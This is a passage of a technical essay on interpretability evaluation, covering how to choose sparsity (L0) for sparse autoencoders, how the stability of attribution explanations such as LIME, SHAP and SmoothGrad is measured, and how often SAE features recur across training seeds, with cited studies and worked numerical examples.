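A limit also has to specify whether it applies to every explanation or to the average. Dai and colleagues compared explanations for different demographic groups, using six attribution methods on three datasets, and found that the groups differed most in fidelity and sparsity. An average length of four inputs could therefore hide a group of applicants who regularly get seven. Applying the limit to every explanation would prevent this, but cutting that group's explanations from seven inputs to four may make them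 less faithful, which could also be unfair.

### How researchers choose L0 for an SAE

Researchers choose an SAE's level of sparsity before or during training, and the features it learns depend on that choice. A bank, by contrast, can shorten an attribution after computing it.

Some designs, such as TopK and BatchTopK, set L0 (the average number of features active at once) directly. TopK keeps the k strongest features on each token. BatchTopK keeps an average of k per token across a batch, so a complicated token can have more active features than a simple one. Other designs add a penalty for activity to the training objective, and researchers adjust the penalty until L0 reaches the value they want.

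To compare designs, researchers typically train each one at several values of L0 and plot reconstruction error against L0. The error falls as L0 rises because more features can reproduce the original activations more accurately. The design with the lower curve is considered better. The plot does not show which value of L0 to use, so researchers choose one by taste or custom.

Reconstruction can be hard to judge even on its own. A common score, loss recovered, puts the SAE's output back into the language model and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token:

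(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

H is the model's normal loss, H* is its loss with the SAE's output in place of the real activations, and H₀ is its loss with the activations set to zero. If these are 3.0, 3.2 and 10.0 (invented figures), the score is 0.97. Even a score this high is weak evidence that the SAE is good, because setting the activations to zero harms the model so much that almost any replacement would score well by comparison.

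In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested how much the choice of L0 matters. The benchmark has eight evaluations, most of which go beyond reconstruction. The March 2025 version includes seven SAE designs, each with three dictionary sizes and six sparsity levels, from an L0 of about 20 to about 640. The SAEs were trained on two small language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Karvonen and colleagues describe 20 to 200 as the range people typically use.

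No value of L0 was best for everything. In the first release, from December 2024, they found the following:

- A language model that saw only a feature's description was better at predicting where the feature would activate if L0 was low.
- Reconstruction was better if L0 was high.
- One evaluation removes a misleading association from a classifier, for example by switching off features for gender in a classifier that is supposed to recognise professions. It usually worked best somewhere between 20 and 200.
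- A closely related evaluation checks whether switching off the features for one category leaves the others alone. It usually did significantly better at a higher L0.

Karvonen and colleagues call the difference between the last two confusing, since both are supposed to measure whether an SAE keeps separate concepts apart. If two such similar tests favour different L0 values, a team can't determine the right L0 from whichever benchmark is available.

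Low L0 values also cause feature absorption. Suppose one feature is active on words that start with S and another on the word "short". Because "short" always starts with S, the SAE can use one active feature instead of two by building the S information into the feature for "short" and leaving the general one off. The general feature then misses "short", even though the word fits its description. A researcher who relied on it to find every word starting with S might get 95% of them and not know why the rest were missing. A stricter limit on L0 can therefore make an individual feature harder to describe correctly.

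The results also cast doubt on choosing an SAE by its curve of error against L0. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size, did slightly worse than other designs on this curve. Within the usual range of L0, however, they did best on five of the eight evaluations in the 2025 version.

### Whether the wrong L0 gives the wrong features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value. If a model represents about 11 concepts at a time at a certain layer, an SAE with an L0 of 5 will learn features that each mix several of those concepts.

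Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show this with artificial data, where they know the right answer. Each concept is a direction at right angles to all the others, and each activation is the sum of the concepts present. In the smallest experiment there are five concepts, each present 40% of the time, so the true L0 is 2. One concept tends to occur with each of the other four. An SAE trained with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. With an L0 of 1.8, the features for the other four concepts each also contained some of the first concept. Training had started from the correct solution, so it must have moved the SAE away from it.

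The reason is the reconstruction error. In a simplified example, suppose the SAE can activate only one feature on a token, the one for concept B, and concept A is also present in 60% of those cases. If the feature contains only B, the SAE misses A completely and the average squared error is 0.6. If the feature also contains 0.6 of A, the error is

0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

The feature is now wrong in every case, because A is never 60% present, but the average error has fallen by more than half. An SAE trained only to minimise error will learn the mixture.

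The reverse happens with concepts that rarely occur together: the feature for one contains a negative component of the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a French poetry feature with a negative component of Harry Potter. They expect this kind of contamination to be widespread because most pairs of topics seldom occur together in ordinary text.

Their larger experiment has 50 concepts and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE they built by hand from the correct concepts. The trained SAE would therefore look better on the usual plot of error against L0, even though its features are wrong. They also prove that below the true L0, the correct features aren't a local optimum, so more training or a better starting point won't lead to them.

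Setting L0 too low does more harm than setting it too high. The SAE still learned many correct features at an L0 of 18, but at 5 every feature was affected. When L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training, the SAE ended with the correct features, but when it was raised from 2 to 11, the SAE never fully recovered. Starting high is therefore safer when the right value is uncertain.

In a real language model nobody knows the true L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure. If features contain pieces of the same concepts, their directions will be more alike. They compute the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of the SAE's h directions:

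c = 2 / (h(h − 1)) × Σ |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|

Cosine similarity is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. In the artificial data, c was lowest at the true L0 of 11. On Gemma-2-2B, the L0 their method picked coincided with the best performance at sparse probing, which uses a few features to classify texts. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

The experiments are strong evidence against very low values, and the mechanism is simple enough that it probably operates in real models too. The case for a single correct value is weaker. It assumes that the model represents concepts as separate directions, which is part of the dispute about SAEs. The toy concepts are all at right angles, but related concepts in a language model, such as rivers and lakes, may have similar directions even in a perfect dictionary. The check on Gemma relies on sparse probing, and the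 SAEBench results suggest that performance on another task might have peaked at a different value.

Some of the variation in SAEBench is compatible with a true L0. Karvonen and colleagues found that the best L0 for sparse probing differed significantly between layers, as one would expect if layers represent different numbers of concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the correct L0 also depends on the training data. Even if they are right that a correct L0 exists, the value for one layer and dataset could be wrong for another, so there is no universal number to publish as a standard.

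### Description length

Another approach measures how much information it takes to state an explanation. Karvonen and colleagues, following Lee Sharkey, describe the choice of dictionary size as a trade-off between a short description and a low reconstruction error. In 2024 Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed using description length as a criterion for SAEs.

The idea can be illustrated with a message between a sender and a receiver who both have the SAE's dictionary. The sender describes one activation by naming the active features and giving their strengths. Naming a feature from a dictionary of 16,384 takes 14 bits. With another 8 bits for its strength, each active feature needs 22 bits, so an L0 of 60 takes 1,320 bits per token. A dictionary of 65,536 features needs 16 bits per name. If it reaches the same reconstruction error with an L0 of 50, the message takes 50 × 24 = 1,200 bits, so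 the larger dictionary gives the shorter description. (The L0 values are invented.) Sending Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 raw activation values at 8 bits each would take 18,432 bits.

This improves on L0 by accounting for dictionary size. L0 counts a feature from a dictionary of a hundred the same as one from a dictionary of a million, although identifying the second takes more information. Without some penalty for dictionary size, one could reach an L0 of 1 by giving every activation its own entry, which would explain nothing.

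Someone using this criterion still has to decide how much error is acceptable, because a less accurate message can always be shorter, down to no message at all. They also have to choose the precision of the strengths. At 4 bits instead of 8, the two messages above would take 1,080 and 1,000 bits. Description length can rank SAEs that have the same reconstruction error, but the acceptable error has to be based on how the SAE will be used, and Google DeepMind's researchers said they couldn't work out what that error should be.

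Choosing the SAE with the shortest description can also select the wrong features. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's example with 50 concepts, suppose we accept an error of 2.73. The SAE with mixed features reaches this with five active features. The correct SAE has an error of 4.88 with five, so it would need more active features to reach 2.73, and its description would be longer. The correct features would give the shorter description only if the limit on error were much stricter.

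Of the two proposals, a true L0 is less likely to be just a convention, because the wrong value damages the features whatever they are used for. But it is a limit on training and doesn't determine how many features a person should have to read. If a layer represents 150 concepts at a time, an SAE may need an L0 of 150 to learn them properly, but hardly anyone will read 150 descriptions for every token. A researcher can train the SAE at that value and then show readers only the ten strongest features. Those ten will describe the activation less completely, by an amount the researcher can measure, but each is more likely to represent a single concept than if the SAE had been trained to use ten.

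## How much an explanation may change when the input barely does

Measuring stability usually takes at least two explanations, while sparsity can be measured from one. The second explanation can come from another run or from a similar input, and some papers compare something else. A requirement of "stability of at least 0.95" therefore means little without a statement of what to compare.

### Four quantities with one name

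Recent papers use the word for at least four things:

- How well repeated runs on one input agree. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, call this stability, while Dai and colleagues call it consistency.
- How little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. This is what Dai and colleagues mean by stability. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos compare real cases that lie close together and call the result regularity.
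- How similar the explanations are within a class. Dutta, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Interpretations of Protein Language Model Representations via Differentiable Graph Partitioning*, average the similarity over all pairs of proteins in a class.
- How steady the faithfulness score stays as explanations get longer or shorter. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, use this version for graph networks.

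(Whether retrained SAEs learn the same features is a separate question, because there the explainer's training changes.)

Similarity between explanations within a class is a doubtful sign of quality. If a model recognises two enzymes of the same class by different features, correct explanations will differ and the score will fall. In their main text, Dutta and colleagues describe stability as robustness to perturbations, but their formula compares different proteins without perturbing any of them.

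The fourth version can give a method a good score just because it has no length setting. Chen and colleagues measure fidelity at five sparsity levels, then calculate how far the value at a given level is from the average, so 0 is perfect. On MUTAG, a dataset of molecules, their method had a gap of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, against 0.15 for a competitor whose explanations depend on a size parameter. They attribute the small gap to their method being unaffected by parameter settings. But a method that returns the same subgraph at every level will score about zero even if the subgraph is wrong. Their method also had the highest fidelity in the comparison, which is much better evidence for it.

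### Formulas for the first two

Write E(x) for the list of scores that an explanation gives to the inputs x. For reruns, Dai and colleagues compare one run, E₀, with m further runs:

inconsistency = (1/m) × Σ ‖E₀(x) − Eⱼ(x)‖₁

The double bars with a 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. A method with no random element always gets 0. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos instead average the cosine similarity between all pairs of runs. Cosine similarity ignores size, so it treats an explanation as identical to a copy with every score doubled.

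For small changes to the input, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, use the local Lipschitz ratio. It divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input and takes the largest value within a distance ε of x:

L(x) = max ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave out the division. Their max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation within a radius r:

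S(x) = max ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖, over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

In both formulas the double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. Lower values mean more stability.

Measured stability also depends on how thoroughly researchers search for the worst x′. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 evaluations per input for most methods, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. They found LIME and SHAP less stable than the gradient-based methods. A shorter search can only make a method look more stable, so the lower limit doesn't explain this result. They set ε to 0.1 and proposed no acceptance threshold because they believed no single value of the ratio is ideal for every application.

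### Two correct explanations that differ completely

One example is a model that returns the larger of its two inputs, f = max(x₁, x₂), with its gradient used as the explanation. The gradient measures how fast the output changes with each input. At (1.00, 0.99), a small change in x₁ changes the output by the same amount and a small change in x₂ has no effect, so the gradient is (1, 0). At (1.00, 1.01), x₂ is the larger input, so the gradient is (0, 1).

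When the input moved by 0.02, the explanation moved by √2, or 1.414, a ratio of about 71. Both explanations are exactly right about the model at their own points, but a system that discards unstable explanations could discard both.

For the points (1.00, 0.995) and (1.00, 1.005), the input moves half as far, the explanation changes as much as before, and the ratio doubles to 141. A cut-off of 100 would accept the first pair and reject this one, although the model and the method are the same. The ratio grows without limit as such pairs get closer together.

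Max-sensitivity doesn't grow in this way, because the change is at most 1.414, but it does depend on the radius. The nearest point to (1.00, 0.99) at which x₂ takes over is about 0.007 away, so the score is 0 for a radius of 0.005 and 1.414 for a radius of 0.01.

Averaging can miss the change altogether. Dai and colleagues add random noise to the input five times and average the differences between explanations. Suppose someone does the same at (1.00, 0.90), choosing five random points within a distance of 0.1. Only 9% of that circle lies where x₂ is larger, so there is a 62% chance that all five points miss that region and the explanation looks perfectly stable.

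Many neural networks use an operation called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For positive inputs, the example max(x₁, x₂) is itself a tiny ReLU network, because it equals ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Yeh and colleagues note that the Lipschitz ratio can be unbounded for gradient explanations of ReLU networks, which is one reason they prefer max-sensitivity.

An explanation method that returns (0.5, 0.5) for every input would score a perfect 0 on both formulas at any radius, even though it would be wrong about the gradient at both points.

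Dai and colleagues argue that when similar inputs get different explanations, it isn't credible that all the explanations are correct. The max function is a counterexample, because when two values are nearly tied, a small change can switch which one determines the output, and the correct explanation changes with it. Their argument is much stronger for reruns on the same model and input.

### Noise in the explainer or a bend in the model

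LIME fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the original model's responses to random variations of the input. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) calls LIME unstable by design because every run generates different variations. The paper also describes SHAP as susceptible to sampling variability and to correlations between inputs because of how it approximates its scores. KernelSHAP, a version that works with any model, estimates the scores from a sample of input combinations. If the main reason given for a loan decision changes from income to debt between two runs for the same applicant, the change comes from sampling noise, not the model.

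Changes between neighbouring inputs are harder to attribute. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola made a barely visible change to a photograph of a dog. The classifier's probability for bull mastiff fell only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the heatmap looked very different. Since the model's output barely changed, one could conclude that the explanation method had failed.

An explanation can change a lot when the input barely does and still be accurate. Between (1.00, 0.995) and (1.00, 1.005), the output of the max function rises by only 0.005, but its gradient flips from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The heatmap of the dog was also based on a gradient, which involves no random sampling, so it probably changed because the slope of the network had changed. This doesn't settle whether anyone wants to know the slope at a single point.

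The simplest test for separating the two causes is to rerun the method on an unchanged input, because any difference must then come from the explainer. If two neighbouring inputs get different explanations, another test is to increase the number of samples. A difference that keeps shrinking was mostly noise, while one that levels off above zero reflects the model or a systematic error in the method.

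Another test uses a linear model, which has the same weights everywhere, so we know its explanations should hardly differ between neighbouring inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that LIME and SHAP were fairly stable on a linear classifier but varied considerably on a small neural network trained on the same kind of two-dimensional data. This suggests that the variation comes from the shape of the model, although a complicated model can also be harder to sample than a simple one.

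One can also check whether each explanation is right about its own input. Yeh and colleagues define infidelity as the average squared error when someone uses the explanation to predict how the output responds to a change I:

infidelity = average of ( I · E(x) − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )²

I · E(x) multiplies the change in each input by that input's score and adds the results. If two neighbouring explanations differ but both have low infidelity, the difference reflects a real change in the model's behaviour. Yeh and colleagues also show that if an explanation varies much more than the model does around some input, its infidelity must be large at some point nearby.

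*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) derives a minimum level of robustness for several explanation methods, including SHAP, from the probability that the model is smooth near an input. If a method does worse than this minimum on a model known to be smooth, the likely cause is a fault in the computation, such as too few samples. On a model with sharp bends, the guarantee is weak and an unstable explanation may be accurate.

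### Buying stability with smoothing

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients. Applied to the max function with noise of standard deviation 0.1, it gives about (0.53, 0.47) at (1.00, 0.99) and (0.47, 0.53) at (1.00, 1.01). The ratio of the change in explanation to the change in input drops from 71 to about 4, and halving the distance between the two inputs no longer doubles that ratio.

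*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad and C-LIME, a variant of LIME, have finite Lipschitz constants if the model's gradients are bounded. The constant is proportional to the largest gradient divided by the standard deviation of the noise, so adding more noise is one way to meet a limit on the ratio. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 would reduce the ratio to about 2.

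The accuracy of the smoothed explanation depends on the size of the input changes that matter. For very small changes, the gradient (1, 0) is exact at (1.00, 0.99) and the smoothed explanation (0.53, 0.47) is wrong. If both inputs vary by about 0.1, however, x₂ will often exceed x₁. For random changes of that size, smoothing lowers the infidelity from 0.0089 to 0.0045, as well as making the explanation more stable.

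*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) draws the same distinction and concludes that the tension is between fidelity at a point and average fidelity over a neighbourhood, and that stability and fidelity aren't strictly opposed.

More recently, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos replaced LIME's linear model with a neural decision tree, which uses gradual transitions instead of the hard cut-offs of an ordinary decision tree. They prove that explanations based on the gradient of such a tree change continuously with the input. But continuity doesn't limit how fast an explanation may change, so the proof doesn't establish whether a particular threshold is met. The proof also applies to one fixed tree, while LIME fits a new model for each input it explains.

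### Whether stable explanations are better

A strict limit would mostly remove bad explanations if stability tracked quality, and Yeh and colleagues provide some evidence that it does. On the MNIST handwritten digits, smoothing the gradient reduced its max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. They also give conditions under which smoothing must reduce infidelity.

But the most faithful explanation in their tests on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, was also the least stable. They designed it to minimise infidelity when square patches are removed from the image. It had an infidelity of 0.04 and a max-sensitivity of 1.33, while the smoothed gradient scored 0.24 and 0.59. A max-sensitivity limit of 1 would reject the more faithful explanation and accept the smoothed gradient. The comparison favours the first method, because infidelity was scored with the same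 kind of patch removal it was designed for, but stability clearly wasn't a substitute for measuring faithfulness.

*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) found a similar mismatch with logistic regression and naive Bayes, two simple models with known correct explanations. LIME appeared to be the least robust of three methods but the most accurate. SHAP was the most robust by the local Lipschitz ratio, while a method called LPI was the most robust by two measures based on the five most important inputs.

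Bouyahia and Kalogeratos compared three versions of LIME on eight datasets. The versions differ in the simple model that LIME fits around the input. Fidelity here is R², the share of the variation in the original model's outputs that the simple model reproduces, so 1 is perfect. The table shows results for three of the datasets.

| Dataset | Simple model | Agreement between reruns | Similarity between neighbours | Fidelity |
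|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | Linear | 0.999 | 0.834 | 0.297 |
| California Housing | Decision tree | 0.999 | 0.864 | 0.890 |
| California Housing | Neural decision tree | 0.973 | 0.794 | 0.960 |
| Digits | Linear | 0.980 | 0.654 | 0.243 |
| Digits | Decision tree | 0.961 | 0.512 | 0.440 |
| Digits | Neural decision tree | 0.816 | 0.563 | 0.577 |
| Ames Housing | Linear | 0.998 | 0.976 | 0.865 |
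| Ames Housing | Decision tree | 0.996 | 0.903 | 0.506 |
| Ames Housing | Neural decision tree | 0.990 | 0.893 | 0.713 |

On California Housing, the linear version gives almost the same explanation every time, but it misses most of what the model does nearby. On Digits, a threshold of 0.95 for reruns would accept the two less faithful versions and reject the most faithful one. This pattern doesn't hold on Ames Housing, where the linear version has the highest score in all three columns. Stability alone evidently doesn't distinguish a simple model that fits well from one that is too rigid to vary.

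Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that slightly lower stability may even help, since varied explanations increase the chance of finding the most faithful one. This would only help someone who runs the method many times and checks the fidelity of each result, because a person who gets one explanation cannot tell whether it came from a good run.

Yeh and colleagues tested whether explanations with better infidelity scores help people, using pictures of birds and frogs with a caption in one half of the image. One model relied on the picture and another on the caption, and 16 people had to work out which from the explanations. With the plain gradient, they were right 47% of the time, about the same as guessing. Smoothing reduced its infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but accuracy only rose to 50%. With an explanation optimised for infidelity, accuracy was 88%. Each figure is based on about 32 answers,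 so the difference between 47% and 50% is one answer, but the gap to 88% is large. Yeh and colleagues defined infidelity here by removing one half of the image, so the score measured precisely what participants needed to know.

### Changing the model instead of the input

An explanation that never changes passes every stability test, so it is useful to add a test that rules out such explanations. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed randomising the network's weights and checking whether the explanation changes. If it stays the same, it can't depend much on what the network learned. Yeh and colleagues report that several heatmap methods failed this test because they produced the same maps after the weights were randomised.

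They also ran a version of this test themselves, randomising the last layer of an image classifier and calculating the rank correlation between the old and new heatmaps, where 1 means the pixels come in the same order of importance. For the plain gradient the correlation was 0.17, which they considered a pass. When they dropped the minus signs, so that pixels counting for and against the class looked alike, the correlation rose to 0.57. For the smoothed gradient it was 0.10 with signs and 0.62 without.

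So the same explanation can pass or fail depending on whether someone drops the signs, as is common when displaying heatmaps. Yeh and colleagues didn't say what correlation would be too high. Smoothing made the unsigned maps more stable but also slightly more alike across the two networks. A team that requires stability should at least run this test too, because it catches explanations that are stable only because they ignore the model.

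### Explainers and measures that disagree

Two explainers can also give different answers for the same input without either being wrong. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which measure how much each input adds to the output, averaged over every order in which the inputs can be added. For the max function, with absent inputs set to zero, the exact Shapley values at (1.00, 0.99) are 0.505 and 0.495, while the gradient is (1, 0). The Shapley values divide the output between the inputs, and the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in each one.

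The stability scores of the gradient and the Shapley values differ just as much. At (1.00, 1.01) the Shapley values are 0.50 and 0.51, so their ratio between the two points is about 0.8, compared with 71 for the gradient. A limit of 10 would exclude the gradient here and accept the Shapley values. Both are exact but answer different questions, so the limit would in effect determine which question gets answered.

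Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also found that LIME and SHAP often gave inconsistent explanations of their small neural network. When scores are estimated, such a disagreement could come from sampling noise, from the difference in what the methods compute, or from both, so a team should check the reruns before interpreting it.

The measures of quality don't agree either. Maeß, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, examined how scores respond to an explainer's settings. For each image, they computed a heatmap for every class, scaled each heatmap to sum to 1, and used the heatmaps as the columns of a matrix. They then calculated the matrix's singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how strongly the matrix amplifies a signal in different directions.

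A large σ₁ allows noise to grow, so they define stability as 1/σ₁. This is yet another meaning of the word, since it describes the noise in one image's heatmaps and never compares two images. If all the other singular values are zero, the heatmaps for different classes are just rescaled copies of each other. To detect this, they define sensitivity to the class as √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) and multiply the two to get a combined score:

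√(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁

They compared this score with two common measures, entropy and a version of deletion AUC based on pixel removal. They tested SmoothGrad at several noise levels and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network layer by layer. LRP's γ setting gives more weight to positive contributions. The table shows the settings that scored best on ImageNet under each measure.

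| Measure | Best SmoothGrad noise | Best γ for LRP |
|---|---|---|
| Combined spectral score | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Pixel removal | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Entropy | 0.03 | 0.30 |

For SmoothGrad, the recommended noise level differs by a factor of about ten across the three measures. This is partly due to entropy, which Maeß and colleagues found can give a good score to clearly noisy heatmaps. But the levels recommended by the other two measures also differ, by a factor of three for SmoothGrad and more than seven for LRP. The results are medians over 100 images, and only four noise levels were tested, so the exact optima are uncertain. Maeß and colleagues advise caution about drawing general conclusions from any one measure. A team that tunes its explainer to pass a threshold on one measure could easily move it away from the setting that scores best on another.

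### What a limit could be based on

Rerun noise is the easiest kind of instability to set a limit for, because nobody benefits from it and more computation usually reduces it. In an invented example, LIME gives income an average score of 0.31 and debt 0.29, and each score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, debt scores higher than income in about 32% of runs. Four times as many samples would halve the standard deviation and reduce that share to 17%, and sixteen times as many would reduce it to 3%. A bank could require that the main reason in a refusal letter change in no more than 5% of reruns. Applicants can understand that limit, and it doesn't depend on the units of the scores.

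The test has to use fresh random samples each time. If the bank fixes the random seed, the letter will always give the same reason, but the explanation will be no more accurate.

How much an explanation may change after a small change in the input depends on what the explanation is for. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether an explanation should include background noise in an image if the model reacts to it. They think it probably should when an engineer is debugging the model and needs to know exactly what affected the output. Someone who wants to understand both the model and the thing it models needs an explanation that focuses on the stable, relevant aspects. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola would require that explanation to be at least as robust as the model, and perhaps more so.

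In the max example, the engineer needs (1, 0), even though this explanation flips at a nearby input. For a person who can realistically change either input by 0.1, (0.53, 0.47) is more useful. The radius in a stability test should therefore match the size of the input changes the reader cares about.

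## How far learned features must recur across training runs

The features an SAE learns depend partly on its random starting weights. Suppose a researcher finds a feature for river names and reports that the model represents rivers at that layer. A colleague then trains the same SAE on the same data, changing only the random seed (the number that determines the starting weights), and finds no such feature. The original feature may still be useful, but it is now weaker evidence about the model. Anyone who wants to limit this instability has to decide when two features count as the same and how often a feature must reappear across training runs.

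### How to match the features of two SAEs

A learned feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it activates, and a decoder direction, which is what it adds to the reconstruction. The features come in no particular order, so the river feature could be number 12 in one SAE and number 9,041 in another. Researchers therefore take three steps:

1. They compute the cosine similarity between every feature in one SAE and every feature in the other, usually from the decoder directions.
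2. They pair each feature with a counterpart.
3. They count a pair as a match if its similarity is at least 0.7.

There are two common ways to do the pairing. Nearest-neighbour matching gives each feature its most similar counterpart, even if several features end up with the same one. One-to-one matching uses each counterpart only once, and a procedure called the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. The results can differ, as in this invented example with two features per SAE:

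| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, and both pairs pass. One-to-one matching pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because this gives a total similarity of 1.4, compared with 1.2 for the alternative. Only the A2–B1 pair passes, because A1 is no longer paired with B1, its best match.

In large SAEs, the choice between the two methods seems to matter little. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, got almost the same share of matched features with either method. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that both methods selected nearly identical sets of features.

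Other parts of the rule can greatly change how many features count as shared. Paulo and Belrose count a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both match it to the same feature in the other run, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, applied both this rule and a looser one to SAEs they had trained on images of handwritten digits. Under the looser rule, which requires only that some feature in the other run have a similarity above 0.7, 48% of features recurred, compared with 1.7% under the strict rule.

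### What a similarity of 0.7 means

Two feature directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart. If both have unit length, the component of one along the other has a squared length of 0.7², or 0.49. The other 51% of the squared length is perpendicular, so by this measure two "matching" features can differ more than they overlap.

Two features can also match the same feature in a third run without matching each other. For example, a feature in run A and a feature in run C can both match a feature in run B by lying 46 degrees from it, but if they are on opposite sides of it, they are roughly at right angles to each other.

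On the other hand, 0.7 is far above what chance produces in a large space. The activations of Pythia-160M and GPT-2, another small language model, have 768 dimensions. For n random directions in d dimensions, the similarity of the closest one to a given feature is roughly

√(2 ln n / d)

With 16,384 directions and 768 dimensions, the formula gives 0.16, which is a slight overestimate. A match at 0.7 is therefore not due to chance, though the two features may not be the same.

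The 0.7 cut-off comes from the distribution of similarities between matched features. Paulo and Belrose found two peaks, one of close counterparts and one of pairs with little in common, and 0.7 separates them reasonably well. Song and colleagues provide a rough check on whether close counterparts also mean the same thing. They had a language model rate the similarity of the two features' descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. This supports a cut-off somewhere in this region, but the top group spans 0.58 to 1, so its average can't show whether 0.6, 0.7 or 0.9 would be best.

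### How many features recur

Paulo and Belrose (ICLR 2026) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M and found that they shared only 42% of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features on the much larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

Training more SAEs reduced the share of features that appeared in only one of them, but slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that falls to zero, so some features might never recur however many SAEs one trains.

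The share fell when the SAEs had more features and when k, the number of features active on each token, was higher. It rose with longer training. Earlier studies had found that SAEs for GPT-2 shared more than 90% of their features, but those SAEs were smaller and had a different design.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used an SAE with only 15 features to sort a reasoning model's sentences into types, such as checking an intermediate result. They retrained the SAE with five seeds and compared every pair of runs. On average, 14 of the 15 features (93.3%) matched at a similarity threshold of 0.7, and the mean similarity was 0.886.

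A single recurrence threshold doesn't work for both small and large SAEs. At 90%, the SAE with 15 features would pass and the large ones would fail, even though they may contain thousands of features that recur reliably. The small SAE could pass a 30% threshold with only five recurring features, which would make it useless as a list of reasoning types.

The share of features that recur can also rise because an SAE has fewer live features. Jedryszek and Crook penalized large weights when training SAEs for Pythia-70M. The share of live features that met the strict rule across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But at k = 40 the penalty also reduced the number of live features from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of recurring features rose from fewer than 330 to roughly 600.

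That may still be an improvement. When Jedryszek and Crook added a feature's direction to the model's activations, the text changed in the expected way in 13.0% of trials with the penalty and 6.3% without it, counting only features with a valid description. They suspect that a smaller SAE without the penalty would learn similar features, but they didn't test this. Anyone who sets a limit on the share should therefore also ask for the number of live features.

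### Average agreement between runs

Song and colleagues avoid the cut-off by averaging the similarities. Their score, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), compares the decoder directions a and a′ of two SAEs with n features each:

PW-MCC = (1/n) × Σ |cos(aᵢ, a′ⱼ)|, summed over the one-to-one pairs with the highest total

The vertical bars remove the sign, so two features that point in exactly opposite directions count as a perfect match.

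The PW-MCC is an average, so it doesn't show how agreement is distributed across features. A PW-MCC of 0.80 could mean that every matched pair has a similarity of 0.80, in which case all the features would pass a cut-off of 0.7. It could also mean that four in five features are identical across runs and the other fifth have a similarity of zero, so they don't recur at all.

TopK SAEs scored 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B, and Song and colleagues conclude that high consistency is achievable. Common features agreed much better across training runs than rare ones. On Pythia-160M, the rarest group, active on fewer than 2.4 of every million tokens, averaged a similarity of 0.51, against 0.96 for the most active group, though the groups had only 127 and 33 features. This supports their warning that researchers who rely on consistency scores may overlook features for minority groups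 or low-resource languages.

They also give a theoretical reason to expect agreement from TopK SAEs. Suppose two SAEs reconstruct the data perfectly with k active features, and no two combinations of k activations produce the same output. Given suitable data, both must have learned the same features, apart from order and scale.

However, the theorem's "suitable data" is a set of k × C(n, k)² examples, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. For 16,384 features and k = 20, that is about 10¹³³ examples, while the SAEs in the experiments trained on 500 million tokens. Fewer examples might also be enough, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a real SAE. Song and colleagues therefore treat a high score on a language model as evidence of approximate consistency.

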